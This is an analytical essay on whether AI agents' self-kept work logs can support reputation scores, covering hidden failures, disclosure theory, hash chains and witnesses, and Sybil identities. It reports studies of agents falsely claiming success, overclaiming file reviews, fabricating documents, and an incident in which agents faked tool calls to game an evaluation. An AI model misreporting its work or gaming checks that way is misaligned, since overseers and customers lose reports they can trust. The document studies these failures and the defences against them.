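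Summaries can also omit errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error, and its output showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. The agent may have filtered the output just to keep it short, but its verdict was unsupported, and an entry based on it would have recorded a false outcome.

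### What hidden failures do to the success rate

Suppose Porter does N jobs and succeeds in a share p of them. The operator records all the successes but hides a share h of the failures. The record then contains pN successes and (1 − p)(1 − h)N failures. N cancels out of the success rate, leaving

recorded rate = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h))

If p is 0.70 and the operator hides two thirds of the failures, the recorded rate is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875. In terms of odds, Porter really has seven successes for every three failures, but its record shows seven for every one.

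| True success rate | One third of failures hidden | Two thirds hidden | Nine tenths hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| 70% | 78% | 87.5% | 96% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

An agent that fails half its jobs and hides nine tenths of those failures has a slightly better record than an honest agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

The SwarmScore V1 formula shows how much an operator could gain by leaving out failures. An agent with 150 browser sessions and 100 paid jobs, 70 percent of each successful, scores 700. If its operator drops 30 of the 45 failed sessions and 20 of the 30 failed jobs, the record shows 105 successes in 120 sessions and 70 in 80 jobs, and the score rises to 875. That is enough for the ELITE tier, and it reduces the hold on a $1,000 payment from $440 to $300. The example is hypothetical, because in Stone's draft the marketplace keeps the data,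 so an operator couldn't simply drop the failures. An agent with a short record would gain nothing by doing so anyway, since its early failures don't lower its score.

Relabelling failures raises the score more than omitting them. If the operator logs two thirds of the failures as successes, the recorded rate is p + (1 − p)h = 0.90, for a score of 900. The total number of jobs stays correct, so a check that only counts jobs would not detect the change.

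A relying party that knew h could correct for omitted failures by multiplying the recorded odds by 1 − h, but the operator has no reason to reveal h. From a recorded rate of 87.5 percent, the furniture maker can conclude only that the true rate is at most 87.5 percent, assuming the logged successes happened.

### Why silence should give a bad agent away

The furniture maker could instead treat missing evidence as bad news. Economists have a well-known argument that sellers who expect this will disclose everything. Milgrom (1981) developed it in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman developed it independently.

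Suppose five agents have true success rates of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and each holds a certificate that proves its rate. If none of them shows its certificate, a buyer expects the average, 70. The agents at 80 and 90 do better by showing theirs. The average of the remaining three is then 60, so the agent at 70 shows its certificate too. That lowers the average to 55, so the agent at 60 does the same. Only the worst agent gains nothing from disclosure, and the buyer can now infer its rate because it is the only one that hasn't shown a certificate. Economists call this unravelling.

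Unravelling requires that nobody can forge evidence, though an agent may withhold it. Porter's operator writes the evidence, so an agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time can present a record that shows 90 percent.

The buyer also has to know that the evidence exists. The five agents can't pretend to have no certificates, but the furniture maker doesn't know how many jobs Porter took on. If it receives 48 entries, it can't tell whether there should have been 60.

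Disclosure also has to be free, or an agent may keep quiet just to avoid the expense. This premise comes closest to holding for Porter, since adding a line to a log takes almost no effort. But if a customer wants a job's details kept confidential, the operator has a respectable reason for a gap in the log.

Finally, the buyer has to treat missing records as failures. Porter's formula instead leaves a missing job out of both counts, as if the job had never taken place. If the furniture maker knew the true number of jobs, N, it could count every unrecorded job as a failure. The success rate would then be pN/N = p whatever share of failures the operator hid, so the operator would gain nothing by hiding them.

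That rule wouldn't help against fabrication. An operator that relabels its failures as successes leaves no missing records for a buyer to count, so the buyer needs both a reliable count of jobs and outcomes that the operator can't forge.

Unravelling is often incomplete even among ordinary sellers. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) ask why sellers don't disclose voluntarily as the argument predicts. They count a seller's own statements as quality disclosure only if someone can verify them independently, and treat unverifiable claims as marketing. A history that only Porter's operator can check would count as marketing by that standard.

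### When the evidence may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises Dye's result for sellers. If some sellers have no information about their quality, sellers with bad information can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

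Suppose, for example, that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, three-quarters of sellers have proof of their quality, and buyers can't tell which ones do. Buyers value a silent seller at the average quality of all silent sellers. Sellers with proof then hide it if their quality is below 33.3. A quarter of all sellers are silent because they have no proof, and their average quality is 50. Another quarter are hiding proof of low quality, and their average is 16.7. The two groups together average 33.3, so a seller at exactly that quality does equally well by showing proof or hiding it. If only half of sellers have proof, the cutoff rises to 41.4. If all of them do, it falls to zero and unravelling is complete.

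A gap in Porter's log is similarly ambiguous. The operator may have hidden a failure, but the customer may also have cancelled, or the logging server may have been down. The more innocent gaps there are, the less suspicion each one deserves. An operator that wants to hide failures therefore benefits if everyone knows its log is unreliable.

### When a false report has a price

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a case in which lying is possible but penalised. This falls between the cases of Milgrom's sellers, who can't lie, and Porter's operator, who can lie without penalty.

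An agent privately knows the probability p that an action will succeed, and reports a probability r. Once the outcome is known, a strictly proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, so that its expected reward is highest if it reports exactly p. With the Brier score, a common rule of this type, reporting r instead lowers the expected reward by (r − p)². But a principal also uses the report to decide whether to let the agent act, and the agent values approval for its own sake.

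Lovén and Tarkoma prove that these two uses of the report conflict. Whenever the principal could perfectly separate good agents from bad ones, its best approval rule is not affine, meaning that the chance of approval can't rise in a straight line with the report. Any rule that separates the agents makes some of them exaggerate, but the principal can predict the exaggeration and allow for it.

In their example, the principal wants to approve agents with p of at least 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 to an agent, measured in Brier score. An agent with p = 0.4 will exaggerate as far as 0.7, because doing so worsens its expected score by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. An agent with p = 0.3 would lose 0.16 by reporting 0.7, so it doesn't. The principal can therefore approve exactly the agents it wants by accepting reports of 0.7 or more, even though every agent with p between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7.

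This result doesn't cover Porter's history, because the agent in the model can't write the outcome. Porter's operator can write it, so a false success carries no penalty for inaccuracy. In the model, an agent at 0.4 faces a penalty of at most (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 for exaggerating. If approval is worth more than that, no deterministic approval rule can separate the agents.

The result would apply if Porter predicted its chance of success before each job and the customer confirmed whether the truck had arrived. Even then, the furniture maker could set the right threshold only if it knew how much a smaller deposit is worth to Porter's operator. Catching small exaggerations from outcomes alone would also be slow. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, catching an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes, which means hundreds of deliveries for five percentage points.

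### How often agents misreport their work

AppWorld comes closest to a self-recorded history, because the agents write their own outcomes to a database and separate tests check what they did. Advani looked at failed runs by two agent designs, each using four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Of 1,879 failures with a recorded outcome, the agents logged 1,425, or 75.8 percent, as successes. At that rate, an agent that fails half its tasks would have a recorded success rate of 88 percent. Two other designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their entries did not distinguish successes from failures.

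Advani also studied newer models in simulated customer service. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 ended with a false claim of success and 753 with an admission of failure, while the rest were ambiguous. The share of false claims ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The share was 45 to 48 percent in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checking may discourage false claims, although Advani warns that a single domain of this type can't establish the cause.

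In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on tasks they could complete. They asked the agents to review a set of files, such as a software repository or a collection of proofs, and to state the scope of their review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The measure was lenient, since an agent got credit for a whole file if it saw one line found only in that file.

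Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a full review 52.8 percent of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5 percent of the time, and admitted it 19.6 percent of the time. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file.

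The table uses these counts to show how such agents could affect a score if each agent logged a review as "complete" unless it admitted a gap. It gives results per 100 runs for five of the models.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Would be logged as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 97 |
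| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 80 |

GPT-5.6-luna would tie for the best record despite touching every file less than half as often as Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 would have the worst record of the five because it admitted the most gaps. The models also differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the missing files and rarely claimed to have read them. Claude Opus 5 always said something about its coverage, but it claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs.

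Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. They also used a language model to classify the agents' claims, but they used each agent's tool calls directly to compute which files it had touched.

Agents sometimes invent results when they can't complete a task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools or missing information. When agents couldn't open an attached file, they answered without reporting the problem in 62.5 percent of cases on average. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they fabricated it and passed it off as real in 45 percent of cases. GPT-5 never did this, but it failed to report unreadable files as often as the average model.

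Results from real work are less extreme. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from developers' sessions with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2 percent). A report can contain many claims, so this doesn't mean that 37 percent of the tasks failed.

Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Only 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. In 69.3 percent of cases, the agent had overstated what real work achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, and reported "Done" after pushing the code to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived. This suggests that an agent's own records may contain many real jobs with false outcomes but few wholly invented jobs. However, the sample leaves out false claims that users didn't notice.

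Users' complaints also include misstated actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 such cases, 10.3 percent of the failures it analyses. In one, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files when it had updated 14. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 coding sessions, warns that an agent may seem to have skipped a task that it did outside the chat log. Even a careful reader can therefore wrongly accuse it of making something up.

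### Error or strategy

A strategic misstatement is made because it benefits the agent or its operator, while an error would happen regardless. Both make the score equally wrong. Better tools may fix errors, but an agent or operator with a motive to misreport will look for a way around them.

If agents were merely careless, they should sometimes log finished work as unfinished. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports from a model's internal states, defines this reverse case. The experiments by Advani, Guo and Smyth don't measure how common it is, because they count misstatements only where the agent had failed or left work undone. Some mistakes in Yang's collection do look innocent. In one that benefited nobody, an agent created four to-do files alongside six existing ones and reported a total of 14.

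Other cases are harder to explain by a lack of information. Guo and colleagues describe an agent whose own log contained "Dose found: None" before it gave the user a specific dose of a drug. In the file reviews, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Still, an agent can have the right information available and fail to use it.

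Better evidence would come from testing whether misreporting changes with the conditions. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report any problems, the rate of concealment fell from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. It also fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points when they stopped requiring answers in a fixed format. Neither result proves a motive, since the instruction may have just reminded careless agents to report problems. The second result still matters for log design, because a form that accepts only "completed" or "failed" might create similar pressure.

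Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish, because evaluators couldn't always tell a convincing report from completed work. They did not test this. If they are right, it is harder to classify a false report as an error or a strategy, because an agent could misreport out of a habit that training rewarded, without expecting to gain anything now.

A July 2026 incident is a clearer case of strategy. OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It found that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

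None of the experiments gave an agent or its operator a reputation score to protect. They therefore show how much misreporting can occur without that incentive, but they provide little evidence of what operators would do to get a smaller deposit. If an agent tends to record failures as successes by mistake, its operator can profit by leaving the errors uncorrected, without telling the agent to lie.

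## What a tamper-evident log proves

So far Porter's operator has kept the record in an ordinary file, which it can rewrite without anyone noticing. A tamper-evident log lets other people find out if the operator rewrites entries, though it doesn't prevent the rewriting. For example, suppose the log has four entries. Porter completed jobs on Tuesday and Wednesday, failed one on Friday and completed one the following Monday, and the operator logged each outcome the same day.

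### Chaining the entries

The log relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it. If e₁ to e₄ are the entries and H is the hash function, the log stores

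h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

If the operator changes Friday's entry, e₃, from "failed" to "completed", anyone who recomputes h₃ gets a different value from the stored one. The operator can replace h₃ too, but then h₄ doesn't match. Deleting Friday's entry or moving it ahead of Wednesday's also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions an agent may take, also numbers the rows in its audit log, so its checker can tell a missing row from an altered one.

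A chain doesn't reveal entries deleted from its end. If the operator deletes the failure on Friday evening, before writing anything after it, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that nobody can distinguish such a log from one that was always shorter. Its checker can therefore compare the log with a final hash and entry count stored elsewhere.

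The operator can also change Friday's entry and recompute h₃ and h₄. The new chain is valid, and only someone who kept the old h₄ can tell that the log has changed. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that others still have to trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log.

### Merkle trees and two kinds of proof

A reader who kept h₄ needs every entry to recompute it. A Merkle tree allows shorter proofs. It hashes each entry separately and then combines the hashes in pairs:

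a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For Friday's failure, the proof consists of d and ab. A customer hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get a root. If that root matches the published one, the entry is in the log. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. If the customer saw the entry on Friday and nobody can supply a proof for it on Monday, someone has deleted or changed it.

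A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. On Friday the log had three entries, and its root was H(ab, c). On Monday the root is H(ab, H(c, d)). The proof consists of ab, c and d. A reader who kept Friday's root can recompute it from ab and c, and recompute Monday's root from all three hashes. If both match, Monday's log starts with Friday's three entries, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator has edited, deleted or reordered any of them, nobody can find three hashes that produce both roots.

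### Checkpoints and witnesses

Readers also need to know who published a root and when. In *The Agent Record*, a registry keeps the agents' logs and regularly signs a checkpoint, every five minutes in the working version. The checkpoint states the log's name, number of entries and root, and the time. This design comes from the public logs of website certificates that Laurie described in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). If the registry signs two different roots for the same log at the same size, the signatures prove that it has rewritten the log or kept two versions.

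The draft adds witnesses, outside parties that check and countersign the log's state, because the registry itself may be dishonest. A witness fetches the latest checkpoint, checks the registry's signature and verifies a consistency proof from the last root it saw. If both checks pass, it countersigns the new root and publishes the countersignature where the registry can't write. If the registry removes Friday's failure from the log to help Porter's operator, it can't give the witness a valid proof from Friday's root to Monday's, so the witness refuses to countersign.

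Witnesses also help against a split view, in which the registry shows different logs to different readers. The registry might show the witness a log that includes Friday's failure and show the furniture maker a log that omits it. Each log is valid on its own, but the furniture maker can detect the difference by comparing the root of the log it received with the root the witness countersigned.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested similar layers one at a time. They tried each manipulation at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. They published the roots on a public blockchain, where the operator can't replace them, instead of relying on witnesses.

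| Manipulation | Detected with a hash chain | After adding a Merkle tree | After also publishing the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry. The Merkle tree caught those because the recorder had already stored the hashes of each completed batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that if an attacker takes over the whole computer, detecting a truncated log requires a copy kept elsewhere. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since they estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events on one of the cheaper blockchains would cost $2.30.

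If every witness colludes in a rewrite, a reader who kept an earlier root would notice, but a newcomer would see a valid log with valid countersignatures. *The Agent Record* therefore seems to overstate the protection when it describes such a rewrite as detectable because the hashes wouldn't match. Its description of the witnesses' independence as the system's security parameter is better supported.

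Checkpoints also expose backdating. If Porter's operator invents a delivery in September and dates it to January, the entry first appears under a September checkpoint. The same limit applies when an operator moves an old log into such a system, because signing a record later can't show that nobody altered it earlier (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, *Auditable Agents*, 2026). The draft has a small weakness here. The witness signs the log's root and size but not the time, and the draft doesn't require it to compare the checkpoint's time with its own clock, so a suspicious reader would also want to know when the witness published its countersignature.

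### Four verdicts

The furniture maker would receive a dossier signed by the registry instead of querying the registry for every hash. The dossier is a file containing Porter's keys and entries, the entries' inclusion proofs, and the latest checkpoint. *The Agent Record* requires the checking software to return one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When the software returns it | What the furniture maker can conclude |
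|---|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs hold, and a witness whose key the furniture maker got separately has countersigned the root after comparing it with an earlier one | The log has only grown since the witness's earlier check |
| Consistent-unwitnessed | All proofs hold with a registry key that the furniture maker got separately, but it has no such countersignature | The registry signed this log, but may have rewritten it first |
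| Unanchored | All proofs hold, but every key came with the dossier | The file agrees with itself, and anyone could have made it |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, or a witness refused the root or saw a conflicting one | Something is wrong with the dossier or the log |

The "unanchored" verdict deals with a simple forgery. Anyone can generate a key, invent a registry's checkpoint, sign it along with a flattering history of Porter, and put the key in the same file. Every signature in the file will then verify. The draft therefore requires the verifier to get at least one key from a source independent of the dossier, such as a contract from which the furniture maker copies the registry's key.

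The draft's own software broke this rule. Two outside reviewers examined the verifier within a day, one by reading the code and the other by running it, and each found a different case in which it checked a signature against a key from the file under test. The developers then found the same mistake in their documentation's instructions for running the program. They also found that the verifier accepted forged proofs for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries, because some programming languages cut large numbers down to 32 bits in one step.

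Reviews also found problems with witnesses. A witness that has never seen a log has no earlier root to compare, so its first countersignature shows only that the registry signed something. A registry could deliberately cause this by renaming a log. A witness's refusal also looked much like a countersignature, so software could count it as support for the root the witness had rejected. The current version forbids these errors.

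The reviews improved the draft, but they also show that the label "verified" means little if the checking software is wrong. The developers report that their registry already serves more than 600 AI agents, but nobody outside the project had yet built a verifier from the specification alone.

*The Agent Record* also lets agents sign attestations, which are statements about each other. Another agent might attest that Porter's truck came late, and Porter could dispute this. The registry keeps both statements and must not compute or publish a single-number reputation score from attestations. The draft gives no reason, but a good one would be that a single number hides who made each claim and whether anyone disputes it. The ban applies only to registries and only to attestations, so a separate scoring service could still apply its usual formula to the log entries in Porter's dossier. The furniture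 maker might then take the "witnessed" verdict as support for the score, although the witness checked only whether the log had changed.

### Deleting an entry and never writing it

*The Agent Record* offers proof that nobody has "selectively deleted" parts of an agent's history. This holds for entries that a witnessed checkpoint already covers, but the registry could drop an entry before its first checkpoint, when the witness hasn't seen it yet. The draft recommends that the registry sign a receipt whenever it accepts an entry. If the entry never appears in the log, anyone who has the receipt can publish it as evidence against the registry.

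That receipt goes to whoever submitted the entry, which for Porter's log means the operator or its software. It protects the operator from a careless or hostile registry. If the operator never submits Friday's failure, there is no receipt, and every proof about the remaining entries still holds. The customer can't add the failure to Porter's log, because that requires Porter's key or registry credential. A customer with its own identity at the registry could sign an attestation about the late truck, and Porter's dossier would have to include it. But the furniture maker would then learn of the failure from the customer, not from a proof about Porter's own entries.

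Missing entries are less of a problem for website certificates. A certificate is useful only if the website shows it to browsers, so browsers can refuse any that isn't in a public log. Porter's operator doesn't need to show anyone the record of a failed delivery.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026) proves this point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Zhao asks when an auditor could call a claim such as "a person approves every external email" supported, contradicted or undecidable. An auditor's rule is sound if an auditor following it never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

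Zhao's proof treats the agent and its team as a single audited party, which keeps its own log and can sign it. The proof assumes that this party may leave out actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge their records.

An auditor with no records besides the log cannot determine whether Porter failed only one job that week. In one possible history, Porter did the four jobs in its log and failed only Friday's. In another, it also lost a shipment on Thursday, and the operator did not record it. The operator submits the same four entries in both histories, so the hashes and root are identical, and the witness countersigns the same checkpoint. The auditor's rule must therefore return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported"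 would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

If an unrecorded violation could always have happened without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, no sound rule can support the claim that no violation occurred. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change this, because they cover only the entries that the operator submitted. They can help show that those entries were not altered, but not that the log is complete.

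The proof's conclusion depends heavily on the condition about independent records. If Thursday's job had gone through a marketplace that logged it, the auditor could tell the two histories apart. The proof also assumes that the audited party never invents actions, which favors Porter's operator. Without that assumption, the auditor would have to doubt the logged successes as well.

The furniture maker may not need certainty, since it would probably hire Porter if it thought a hidden failure unlikely. The proof rules out only a guarantee that no failure was hidden. But the furniture maker would have to base its estimate on something other than the log, such as the operator's reputation for honesty, because the valid log is the same in both histories.

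Contradicting a claim can be much easier than supporting it. A single authentic failure refutes the claim "Porter never fails", which even a thousand logged successes couldn't establish. But an independent record that contradicts a log may not show who did what. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed and chained log contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. Zhao therefore calls the fourth email undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

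### A valid chain over false entries

Zhao also cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 falsified records, while a log kept elsewhere flagged them all. The preprint is about the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and writes its record.

Dai and colleagues gave one coding harness a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. A separate process logged what passed between the harness and the model. They then compared the two records, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication. The comparison found all 28 changes, while the hash chain remained valid every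 time.

The hash chain's result was certain in advance, because the harness computed the hashes after it had decided what to write. The result shows that a chain can't detect records falsified before hashing, but it doesn't measure how often real harnesses falsify records. The test was also easy for the outside log, which stored exactly the kind of message that the harness omitted or invented.

For a harder test on 84 new runs with a different model, Dai and colleagues set the rules for comparing records in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no fabrications in the 84 unaltered records, and the omissions it reported in 15 of them were real. In another set, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions specified in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. With more exceptions, which Dai and colleagues wrote partly after reading the records,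 it flagged only one unaltered record.

Careful reading wasn't a good substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether records from the first experiment were faithful. One model called 7 of the 14 records with an omission unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other rejected 8 of the 14 with an omission and 11 of 14 honest ones. They did much better at catching the invented sentences, with 14 and 11 of 14 detected. An invented sentence may contradict the rest of a record, whereas a missing reply often leaves no sign that anything was removed.

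For Porter, the experiment has two important limits. First, Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, who runs the outside log, is honest, but Porter's operator is the party under suspicion. Their partial answer is that the model's provider has its own copies of the model calls. They retrieved the copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the outside log exactly. Second, these logs show only what the agent read, wrote and ran on a computer. They might reveal a booking that Porter's record leaves out, but not whether the truck reached Rotterdam on time.

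Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't aim for completeness. It misses any action that bypasses the recording component, though they suggest that trusted hardware could make such a bypass harder. They also warn that nobody can rely on entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer, that a published root can't restore lost data, and that the recorder doesn't capture what agents communicate through other channels. A root may also appear late, either because the blockchain is unavailable or because the operator delays publishing on purpose. Someone therefore has to check that new roots arrive on schedule, because an operator that can delay can wait to see an outcome, such as whether a truck arrived, before publishing.

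### Measuring what is missing

Nian and colleagues separate two ways in which a record can fall short. Their Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail / all relevant actions

Record Fidelity covers only the actions that appear in the log. An auditor needs certain details to reconstruct what each action did in the world, and Record Fidelity is the share of those details that the record preserves, averaged across the actions.

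Porter logged all 48 of its jobs, so its coverage is 1. The rival that left 12 failures out of its log recorded 48 of its 60 jobs, so its coverage is 0.8. Both score 88. Suppose an auditor needs the destination, the promised time, the arrival time and the outcome to reconstruct a delivery. Porter's entries contain only the outcome, so its fidelity is 0.25, and nobody can tell from its log that the Rotterdam truck was four hours late.

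Nian and colleagues rate integrity separately from coverage, on a scale from 0 for an unprotected log to 3 for a signed one. The rival could reach level 3 with a coverage of 0.8. It could also report its integrity level truthfully but falsely claim a coverage of 1, because checking coverage requires an independent count of the jobs.

### Gaps that nobody intended

Ordinary software faults leave some records incomplete. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log that several processes could write to at the same time. The log lost 9.66 percent of its entries with two writers, 21.93 percent with four, and 31.32 percent with eight. It lost none when only one action ran at a time, so a simple test would have missed the problem. Jing eliminated the losses by making the writers take turns, but this made each write about 4.5 times slower. The program that read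 the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them.

Dai and colleagues found another kind of gap in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. If the model sends more than one tool call in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and each saved record still looked complete. Such gaps were much rarer across all five harnesses, where 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

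Random losses shorten Porter's record but don't bias its success rate. If eight writers lose 31 percent of the entries at random, Porter's 48 jobs shrink to about 33, with roughly the same success rate. But the losses may not be random. If Porter is more likely both to fail and to lose entries when handling many bookings at once, its score will rise even though nobody is gaming it. Accidental gaps also give an operator cover for hiding failures, as in Dye's model.

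### What a lie costs once it is in the log

Defenders of tamper-evident logs can reply that logs shouldn't be judged by whether their entries are true and complete, because establishing who wrote an entry and when is already very valuable. *The Agent Record* makes a similar argument, conceding that an operator can direct its agent however it likes but arguing that the operator can no longer deny what it did.

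Suppose Porter's truck never arrives on Friday, and the operator logs the job as "completed". On Monday the customer produces a message from the haulier showing that the truck broke down. The operator could quietly change the entry to "failed" in an ordinary file and claim it had said so all along, but in a witnessed log it can only add a correction. The false entry stays, signed and timestamped before the complaint. If the operator told the same lie about forty other jobs, it can't change those entries either once customers compare their experiences.

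An honest operator also benefits from a tamper-evident log. If a customer accuses the operator of rewriting Friday's entry after the complaint, the operator can show that the entry matches the one the witness saw on Friday.

A signature identifies the key that signed an entry, not the person who used it. *The Agent Record* therefore requires registries to state who holds each key, for example the agent's own operator or a hosting platform. If a thief steals Porter's key, nobody can distinguish the thief's entries from Porter's until someone revokes the key. An operator could also falsely claim a theft, but it would have to revoke the key and explain why it hadn't done so earlier.

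The reply is persuasive for entries that someone can later contradict. The operator then has to weigh a slightly higher score today against the chance that a customer with evidence will find the signed lie. If no customer ever compares the log with what happened, the operator faces no penalty for the lie, however well the log preserves it. Leaving a failure out is safer for the operator, because it hasn't signed anything that the customer's evidence could contradict. Omission would be riskier if the furniture maker made the operator sign a statement that the log contains every job, because a single delivery note for an unlogged job would prove the statement false.

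## New identities and friendly counterparties

The furniture maker could also refuse to count any delivery that the customer hasn't signed for. Porter's operator then couldn't log a failed job as "completed" or invent a delivery to a real customer unless that customer agreed to lie. The operator could still omit jobs, because leaving out an entry doesn't require a signature.

The rule also depends on the customer and the operator being different people, but Porter's operator can hold both Porter's key and the customer's.

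### Trading with oneself

Suppose the operator opens ten customer accounts in the names of invented companies. Each account orders a truck from Porter, pays €100 and signs for the delivery. These accounts are Sybil identities, and doing business with them is self-dealing. The €100 moves between the operator's own accounts, so the operator pays only the marketplace's fee for each job, plus the cost of a truck if it sends one. At a fee of 5 percent, ten jobs without trucks cost €50. These jobs raise Porter's score to 90, which cuts the deposit on a €4,000 shipment by €1,600.

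The customers' signed records will agree with Porter's, but the agreement is worthless as evidence, because the same operator keeps both sets of records.

Operators also have good reasons to run several agents. Porter's operator might use a second agent for customs forms and let Porter hire it, or give each large customer a separate agent to keep their price lists apart. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one project, Olas, held 605 registered identities, each linked to a different service. Such identities become Sybils when they pass for unrelated parties. If the operator declares which agents and accounts it controls, a scoring service can exclude dealings between them from the score.

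### Discarding a whole history

Whitewashing is a larger-scale form of omission in which the operator abandons a name and leaves out every entry recorded under it, including successes. The operator doesn't have to alter the old log, which remains complete and valid under the abandoned name.

Even an agent with a fairly good record can benefit from changing its name, although it loses its successes. Under Porter's formula, a new agent starts at 100 × 1/2 = 50, so Porter would lose 38 points by changing its name. But only a score of 90 earns the smaller deposit. Porter has 43 successes and 5 failures, and needs ten more successes in a row to reach 90, while a new agent needs eight. In general, any agent with fewer than nine successes for each failure can reach 90 sooner under a new name, provided it makes no further mistakes.

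The operator can also run many identities at once and keep the lucky ones. Suppose it registers 100 agents, all running the same software with a 70 percent success rate, and each does ten jobs for real customers. On average, about three of them will have a perfect record, which gives a score of 91.7, and there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will. The operator can then retire the rest and show the furniture maker an agent with a perfect record, whose log is truthful and has no gaps.

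The starting score also limits the immediate punishment for bad conduct, because an agent whose score falls below that level can return to it by changing its name. SwarmScore V1 is better protected against this than Porter's formula, since its newcomers start at 0, the lowest possible score.

### What happened in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004's registries for agents' identities and feedback went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can leave feedback on it. Either can get around that rule by opening another wallet (a blockchain account).

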